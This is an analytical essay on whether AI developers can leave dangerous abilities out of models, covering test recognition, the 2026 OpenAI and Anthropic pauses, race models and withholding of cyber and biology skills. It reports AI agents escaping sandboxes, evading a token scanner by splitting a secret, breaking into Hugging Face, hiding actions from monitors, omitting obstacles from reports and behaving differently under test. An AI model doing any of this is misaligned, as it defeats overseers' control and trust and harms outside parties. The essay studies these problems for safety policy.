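Unfortunately, models seem to be better at recognising tests than at the more useful kinds of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues gave models short texts and asked whether each came from a test, from ordinary use or from some other stage of a model's life. Of the skills they also tested in people, this was the only one at which the median model did better than people. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since few people have practice at recognising the stages of AI development. Answering a direct question is also easier than noticing a test while doing another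 task.

Li and colleagues also conclude that awareness is partly separate from general ability, because progress in language or reasoning does not always improve it. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants a capable model that is poor at recognising tests, but the more advanced models in the study were generally more aware. The knowledge customers want a model to have can also help it detect a test. For example, an agent that knows today's date and what its tools normally return may notice that a supposed company's files all date from the same afternoon.

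Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated system called Gram, which placed Gemini models in simulated jobs where they could commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when Gram was set up to provoke them. Models that correctly recognised a scenario as a test usually acted more safely, but sometimes acted worse.

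This makes the measured rate hard to interpret. Let q be the share of scenarios that a model recognises, b its rate of misbehaviour in those, and a its rate in the rest. The overall rate is then

r = q·b + (1 − q)·a.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2.5% of all test scenarios and recognises 40% of them as tests. If it never misbehaves in the scenarios it recognises, it misbehaves in about 4.2% of the rest. If it misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it recognises, the rate in the rest is only about 0.8%. Researchers who want to know how the model will treat customers therefore need to measure its misbehaviour in recognised scenarios separately, or stop it from recognising the tests.

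Researchers can try to keep a model from recognizing a test by building the test from real work, which leaves fewer signs that it is a test. They can also alter the model's internal activity during the test to weaken any representation of being tested. Neither method has to make the model less useful, because the developer can use both only in testing and sell the unaltered model.

Altering internal activity could still distort the results. If it also damages the model's reasoning, the model may scheme less only because it is less capable, and it will look safer in the test than it is. Researchers can check for this by measuring the model's performance on ordinary tasks before and after the alteration, and by comparing the alteration's effect with that of a random change of the same size. The model might also notice the alteration and infer that it is being tested. In the experiments on LawZero's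 research page, models could often identify the sentence during which researchers had disturbed their activity.

Even imperfect suppression could be valuable. Cohen's argument against relying on tests assumes that a capable agent will recognise every test. If suppression gave each test even a small independent chance of exposing a dangerous model, a long run of clean results would be strong evidence that the model is safe.

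Cotra's talk suggests a further limit. In her account, a scheming model's behavior depends mostly on how much control people still have over it, and a model in ordinary use may know that its developer can still retrain it. Such a model would behave well in a test it mistook for ordinary use. To find out what it would do with a real chance to escape, researchers would have to convince it that people could no longer correct it, and that situation is much harder to fake than a customer's request.

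## Developers' pauses in 2026 and the pressure to resume

Google DeepMind's framework lets the company continue developing a model after it can no longer show that the model lacks dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, although each had rivals close behind. Pausing only delays an ability, so it is not a capability exclusion, but these pauses are evidence of how much restraint a leading company will accept while its competitors keep working. A company that could not accept a two-week delay would be unlikely to leave out long-range planning permanently.

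### What the companies stopped

| What stopped | For how long | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | OpenAI has not said | New tests, further training, and a monitor that follows the whole task |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (summer) | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
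| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models (September) | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs to security, and no live internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; a successor came out seven weeks later | None for this version |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic |

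The first of these pauses bears most directly on planning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was instructed to post results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

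On the one occasion when a developer had to decide what to do about a dangerous long-running agent, OpenAI kept the model's persistence and added supervision, rather than making the model give up sooner or limiting it to short tasks. It considered persistence the source of both the usefulness and the danger. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. Staff got limited access back several weeks before the public heard about the pause.

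The summer training pause followed a worse incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then approved each kind of work separately before restarting it. By 1 September, the largest run was under way again, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. That run was for future versions of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. The company released the current version, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

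On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

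OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to release it in October. The company expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to a report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI withheld the model because it was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. The company kept selling other models, which by late October included GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

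It is unclear whether the delay fixed the problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These results compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so they don't show whether it behaves better than the model OpenAI cancelled.

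Anthropic's pauses began in the summer too. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the initial training of its next model and held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Unlike OpenAI's training pauses, the training delay did not follow a particular incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay was still in force in early December 2026, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if the security and alignment work was not good enough by January.

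### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" in August, and in November its *People must remain in control of the future* said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI published no figure for either. Assuming that each day of pause sets progress back a full day gives a rough estimate of the lost capability. If METR's time horizons double every 89 days, an 11-day pause leaves a company's best agent with a horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been, and a six-week delay leaves it 28% shorter. If they double every 196 days, the losses are about 4% and 14%.

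These estimates are probably too high, because only part of the work stopped. They also show why a pause is much easier to accept than a permanent exclusion. A company that pauses for 11 days stays about 11 days behind, whereas a fixed limit on task length puts it further behind with every new generation of models.

Whether six weeks is a lot depends on the company's lead. In his November essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. Restraint on that scale is harder to explain as a choice that involved no sacrifice for the company.

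Both companies could keep earning while they paused, because their existing agents stayed on sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The blog concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

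Some of the restraint may also have been ordinary quality control. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been hard to sell, which would have given OpenAI a commercial reason for restraint. The pauses after the break-ins are better evidence of restraint, but they also protected OpenAI from legal and political trouble.

Other expenses and restrictions continued after work resumed. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It also trains frontier models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards justify wider access, though OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would be.

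This restriction on affordances outlasted the pause that led to it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' live internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. Two close rivals therefore adopted similar restrictions within weeks of each other, though no law required it. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, so the restriction would cost it little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that cutting data centres off completely would be expensive.

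The pressure to resume is still easy to see. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber abilities, its highest level. Within eight weeks, it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at that level, for half the price of the model it replaced, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI had added safeguards and restricted the most dangerous cyber uses, but each time it judged for itself, and soon, that the safeguards were good enough.

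Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing a report by Axios, says that employees at both companies have debated going further, either by keeping future models inside the laboratories or by stopping the training of more advanced ones. By late November, neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models. Keeping a model inside a laboratory would still leave the developer exposed to it, as shown by the July break-in, which happened before any public release of the agents' work.

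### From individual promises to joint limits

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, the company made the commitment much weaker. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence that competition can undo a commitment before a company has to act on it. The later delays show that Anthropic would still sometimes stop without a firm duty to, but other companies can't base their plans on that kind of restraint.

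In September, Amodei called for joint action in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

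In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation that slows it instead, including a limit on how fast AI can help build its own successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives some indication of how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals must accept it too.

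OpenAI made a similar appeal on 30 November. It proposed that developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and would first require evidence that people can monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It argued that common standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind less cautious ones.

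Others reject a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied the industry did not need one. Meta had just delayed a model over safety and security, so he was objecting mainly to collective restraint. President Trump's opposition matters more for legislation. The Associated Press reported on 29 September, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that he promised not to hold the technology back. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

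Amodei relies on competition between companies as well as law. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits people who admire it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If this works, restraint brings a company better staff, which makes up for some of what it loses by holding back. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks a company that leads the industry to better practices also drives the industry to build more capable systems faster. He adds that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

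An agreement among the leading American companies would also not cover developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American models rarely led Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. So if the leading companies left out an ability that open-weight developers kept, customers might be able to get it elsewhere within months, and nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

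The lag may depend partly on the leaders' own progress, though, because followers can read the leaders' research and train on their models' answers. If followers rely heavily on these, they will take longer to develop an ability that the leaders never build. A lag measured while everyone is racing would then understate how long the ability might stay out of AI systems if the leaders excluded it.

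### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competition can lead developers to take fewer precautions. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

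A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to be disastrous. With n teams, these effects balance at

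s = μ / (n·e),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.8, each chooses a safety level of 0.625, so the chance of disaster is about 38%. A third team raises it to 58%. Halving the enmity between two teams, or doubling μ so that skill matters more than taking risks, removes the danger completely.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public, and that the leading team is ahead by Δ. The team in second place can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It will prefer to let the leader win if (1 − e)·s is at least s − Δ, so the safest level at which the leader can keep its place is

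s = Δ / e,

again with a maximum of 1. With e at 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one ahead by 0.1 chooses only 0.125 and causes a disaster 88% of the time. Averaged over all the leads that could arise between two teams, the chance of disaster is about 59%, compared with 38% when nobody knows anything. Armstrong and his co-authors found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous.

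Anthropic's February policy follows the same logic as the second formula, because it makes the company's willingness to pause depend on its lead. The result about information is awkward for OpenAI, which has begun to publish its perplexity scores in the hope of making common standards possible. A rival could learn from those scores that it is close enough to catch up by cutting corners. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and an agreement between developers would need some shared measure of progress.

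The model also exaggerates the pressure on today's companies. Its race has a single finish line and gives the losers no second chance, whereas in 2026 a company that released an AI system seven weeks late could still sell it. The pauses so far are therefore weak evidence about what developers would do if they believed the next few weeks would decide the race.

### Two developers and a penalty

A simpler example shows what an agreement to exclude an ability would need. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to include long-range planning in their agents. The payoffs are invented, and A's are listed first.

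| | B excludes it | B includes it |
|---|---|---|
| A excludes it | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| A includes it | 14, 5 | 12, 12, before harm |

If B leaves out planning, A gets 14 by including it and 10 by leaving it out. If B includes it, A gets 12 minus its share of any harm by including it too, or 5 by leaving it out. So A will include planning whatever B does, unless its share of the harm from both including it exceeds 7. The same is true of B. If the harm to each is 5, they both get 7, although they could have had 10 by agreeing to leave planning out.

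The developers will want an agreement only if the harm to each of them is greater than 2. If most of the harm falls on other people, both developers may be better off including the ability, and only a government would have a reason to exclude it.

An agreement also has to remove the incentive to break it. Breaking it alone gives a payoff of 14 instead of 10, so joint exclusion holds only if the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the size of the penalty) is greater than 4. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 16, which is more than the offender's entire payoff of 14.

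Suppose the developers agree on a narrower exclusion, and the only developer to include the ability would get just 10.5. An expected penalty above 0.5 is enough to deter a developer from doing so, which means that with the same inspectors the penalty itself needs to exceed only 2. An ability that customers hardly miss, such as recognising tests, should be much easier to exclude by agreement than planning.

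Penalties need not come from a court. If the developers deal with each other repeatedly, B can respond to a breach by including the ability from then on. Suppose both would then get 7 in every later round, and that each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Keeping the agreement is better for A if

10 > 14·(1 − δ) + 7·δ,

which requires δ to be above 4/7, or about 0.57. With a temptation of 10.5 instead of 14, δ need only be above 1/7. But a developer that expects to win the whole race in this round gives later rounds almost no weight, so the threat of retaliation would not restrain it.

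Both kinds of penalty depend on somebody noticing the breach, which is a serious weakness at present. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the day it starts. The company did mention the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so there is some reason to believe it. The blog also doubts that outsiders could check the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, which is exempt. Evaluators working inside the companies could make detection more likely, and would do more to support an agreement than another public promise.

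### Technologies that people have given up

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up on restraint too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that a race to build something that may kill the winner differs from an ordinary arms race. In the example above, a developer that expected to suffer more than 4 in harm from including planning alone would leave it out even without a penalty. Persuading developers of the danger could then partly replace an agreement. Persuasion would not work on a developer who still thought the danger was small, and one such developer might be enough to restart the race.

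Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have restricted or barely pursued. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the bacterium killed half a million people a year. Countries have done very little to clone people or edit the genes of embryos, even though some might have expected a competitive advantage. China imprisoned one of its scientists for editing the genes of babies born in 2018. AI Impacts has collected further cases, including nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

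These cases are good evidence against the claim that somebody always builds whatever is useful, but weaker evidence that companies would leave planning out of AI systems. A country that edited embryos would wait decades for any economic benefit, so it loses almost nothing in any given year by holding back, whereas an AI company can sell a better agent within weeks. Many of the restricted technologies also offend widely held moral views or frighten the public, while people who use coding agents mostly want them to work better.

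Nuclear power is a closer comparison in some ways, because electricity is valuable immediately. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France kept dozens running. Germany could do this partly because it had other power sources and could import electricity. A country that excluded AI planners might buy some of what foreign planners produced, but its companies would have more trouble if they had to compete with those planners for customers. A reactor is also harder to hide than a change in how a company trains a model.

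The closest match to the pauses of 2026 comes from genetics. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, scientists resumed most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and postponed the most dangerous ones. Few of these scientists had commercial products to defend, so halting was easier for them than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic. They also stopped before any known accident, whereas OpenAI stopped training after its agents had broken into another company.

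## Withholding cyber and biological abilities from public models

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic sold their most capable models to the public but kept some cyber and biological abilities for customers they had vetted. Withholding these abilities gives up much less than a pause does, so companies are more likely to keep doing it when they face competition.

A developer can withhold an ability in three ways. It can remove the ability from the model or prevent the model from acquiring it. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. Or it can restrict access by screening requests with separate filters, which it lifts for approved users. Only the first is a capability exclusion in the strict sense, because the other two leave the model able to do the harm.

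OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that show the separate effects of these methods. The company sent GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main public model, a set of advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login system. Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for vetted security researchers, completed 95%. Sol's training to refuse therefore blocked nearly all of these requests, and the filters added little. Yet Sol had much of the skill. It did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of a test of turning a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack.

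### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from gaining an ability by leaving it out of their training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

Their filter first searched every document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and passed without further checks. The strong version of the filter removed all the rest. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

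The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, and on one kind of question they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (further training) the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

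The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a biology paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself, although the researchers point out that its user could too. They also tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This made the models much worse at using the supplied abstracts, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

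The tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about facts, but making a weapon takes more than facts. The finding about unrelated subjects also doesn't show what a vaccine researcher would lose, because she needs the virology that the filter removes. A company that keeps its model's weights (the trained parameters) private could use the weakness to serve trusted users like her, by giving them access to a database of the missing facts.

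### The price of putting the knowledge back

The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but computing is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack on these models would cost about $50, and they consider it enough to reverse the filter. The attacker would also need suitable texts and the skill to fine-tune a model.

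Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. The researchers trained some models on all the available proteins and others without viral proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models predicted the effects of mutations better. The filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. Most of that loss was on proteins from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The filter barely affected predictions for the family that includes influenza.

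Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. By the usual rule of thumb, this took less than half a per cent of the compute used in the original training. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size between the two largest models. If that trend held, restoring the knowledge to a trillion-parameter model would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. That is a long extrapolation, but a government or a well-funded group could afford much more.

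Filtering is weakest for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. Developers also need filtering most for these models, since after release they can't screen requests or check who is using the model. Filtering may still stop people who lack the data or technical skill to fine-tune. When the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't run their own fine-tuning on them, so the filter should last much longer.

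### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Unlearning, which means training a model on everything and deleting the dangerous knowledge afterwards, has worked badly so far, although developers would find it more convenient. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes abilities already in a base model as extremely hard to remove. Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

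In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved some of its parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those parameters, which the researchers set to zero at the end. An attacker then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, about as many as after data filtering, compared with 13 million after a leading unlearning method. Reserving parameters also slowed the model's learning of other subjects by 6%.

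Reserving parameters copes better with labeling mistakes than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A looser filter would keep more of the useful text but let more dangerous text through. With reserved parameters, biology articles that the classifier misses still mostly change the parameters set aside for biology, so researchers can also remove much of what the model learned from those articles.

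In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once by adding a small module to the model for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so a virologist could get the virology module while the public gets none. One training run replaces the five that filtering would need for five kinds of customer. Withholding abilities this way sacrifices less usefulness, because the developer can still sell them to people it trusts.

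Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models are likely to have. The gap between models with and without the removed knowledge widened as the models grew, which is encouraging. But the attacks they tried used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. A model with a module switched off also keeps whatever it can work out from the rest of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, a model with the module for one kind of story switched off still did as well on those stories as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training.

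### Whether cyber skill separates from programming

Cyber skill is harder to isolate than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming. A programmer who repairs memory errors has to find them first, and some of those errors are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. But few programmers ever need to write an exploit, a working attack that uses a vulnerability.

Anthropic experimented with holding back cyber skills when it trained Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. According to The Decoder, the model improved greatly at coding, and its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged from Anthropic's system card that the model's cyber skills were about the same as its predecessor's, while its general abilities had improved. So the attempt may have had some effect, with no visible damage to coding.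 None of these accounts compares the model with a version trained without the attempt, so we don't know whether, or how much, it weakened other abilities.

In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* stated that the company had avoided training the model on cyber tasks. Its cyber skills improved substantially anyway, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, but was far worse at turning them into exploits. It also led some coding tests when it was released.

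If these results hold, a developer could leave out skill at writing exploits and still sell an excellent coding agent, but could hardly do the same with skill at finding vulnerabilities. But the results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the gap may close as general ability improves. OpenAI's experience is less encouraging, since GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the specialised model on some exploitation tests. Sol may have had cyber training of its own, so the two cases aren't directly comparable.

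### The public and restricted versions

Commercial models mostly rely on refusals and restricted access. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would review code for security problems and fix them but would not write even a demonstration exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users.

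Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for approved security and life-science professionals. On the original Fable 5, separate classifiers screened for risky requests and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores that roughly indicate how much the safeguards hinder programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards therefore seem to have reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth, although some of the difference may be chance. The loss in everyday programming could be smaller if security work makes up more of the test than of most customers' programming.

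Biologists lose more. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic says its own protein designers did parts of their work about ten times faster with Mythos 5. It also reports that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs for drug-like proteins worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. A scientist without approval can still use the Opus models, so she loses only the difference between them and Mythos, but that difference could matter a lot in drug research.

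Both companies came under pressure to relax these limits. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users complained about Astra's staggered release, and that Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access. Anthropic reduced the false alarms within three months of Fable 5's release, and also began to let the public version look for vulnerabilities while still blocking exploits. Both companies ended up drawing a similar line between finding flaws and exploiting them, close to where the ability itself seems to separate in Opus 5.

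These restrictions are only as strong as the refusals and filters that enforce them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. But an attacker who gets past these safeguards can use the model's full ability, while they would gain little from a model that lacked it.

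A rival can also copy abilities through distillation, training its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to try to detect this, and it closed off one common method with Fable 5.1. If a rival succeeded, it could release a model with the copied abilities and no safeguards.

### When being unable is worth money

Grace (2026) argues in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* that a missing ability can be an advantage as well as a loss to the customer, because people prefer to deal with someone who couldn't do them much harm. A babysitter would rather look after a child who can't pick locks. Similarly, a company might prefer a human accountant to a brilliant AI if it could be sure that the human, but not the AI, was unable to hack its accounts.

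Suppose hacking skill makes an AI bookkeeper worth $50 a year more to a firm, because it can also check the firm's security. The skill also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the bookkeeper will steal $1 million, an expected loss of $100. The firm should then prefer a bookkeeper without the skill, if it trusts the seller's claim that the skill is missing. If the firm thinks the claim is true with probability k, choosing that bookkeeper saves it $100 × k a year on average but gives up $50 in benefits, so the choice pays only if k is above one half. Leaving out the skill is therefore worth money only when customers can check that it is missing or have good reason to trust the developer.

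Opus 5 provides some commercial evidence for Grace's argument. Because it was worse than Mythos 5 at exploits and risky biology, Anthropic could sell it with lighter safeguards. The company expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It also didn't require Opus 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, as it did with Fable 5 customers. For a time, Opus 5 was Anthropic's best public model for scientific research, because Fable 5, though more capable, routed so many biology questions to another model. Opus 5 was also half the price of Fable 5, so we can't tell from its sales how much customers valued the lighter safeguards.

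A firm gains less from withholding an ability when the harm would fall on strangers, such as the victims of a weapon. Liability or regulation would then have to give the firm a reason to leave the ability out.

### Four tests for an exclusion that could last

An exclusion is more likely to survive competition if it passes four tests:

- The developer loses little revenue.
- The ability separates from the abilities that customers want.
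- Someone can check that it is missing.
- Rivals or users can't cheaply restore it.

The table applies the tests to six candidates. The entries are judgements from the evidence so far, and several could change as models improve.

| What the developer leaves out | Little revenue lost? | Separable? | Checkable? | Hard to restore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Yes, outside the life sciences | Facts mostly, reasoning less so | Fairly well | Only if the weights stay private |
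| Advanced cyber skill | Yes, if limited to exploits | Partly | Fairly well | Only if the weights stay private, and rivals may offer it |
| Self-copying | Yes | The skill no, access to the weights yes | Access yes, skill less so | Only if the weights stay private |
| Unlimited running time | For now | Yes | By the developer | No |
| Persistent memory | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of the model's own tests | Yes | Partly | Poorly | Probably |

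The biology entry is worded cautiously on reasoning because of a result from Mythos 5. Anthropic asked the model to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a problem that matters in gene therapy. The model outperformed specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not trained it for this task. A strong model may therefore work out some of what a filter removed. The filtering experiments used much smaller models, so they could not show how often that would happen.

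To copy itself, a model would have to reach its own weights, move a very large file, obtain computers and start the copy. All but the first are normal jobs for a system administrator, so removing the skills they require would make a coding agent worse. But hardly any customer needs a model to reach its own weights, so a developer can block access to them and lose almost no sales. Blocking access limits the model's opportunity to copy itself without removing the skill. This safeguard doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

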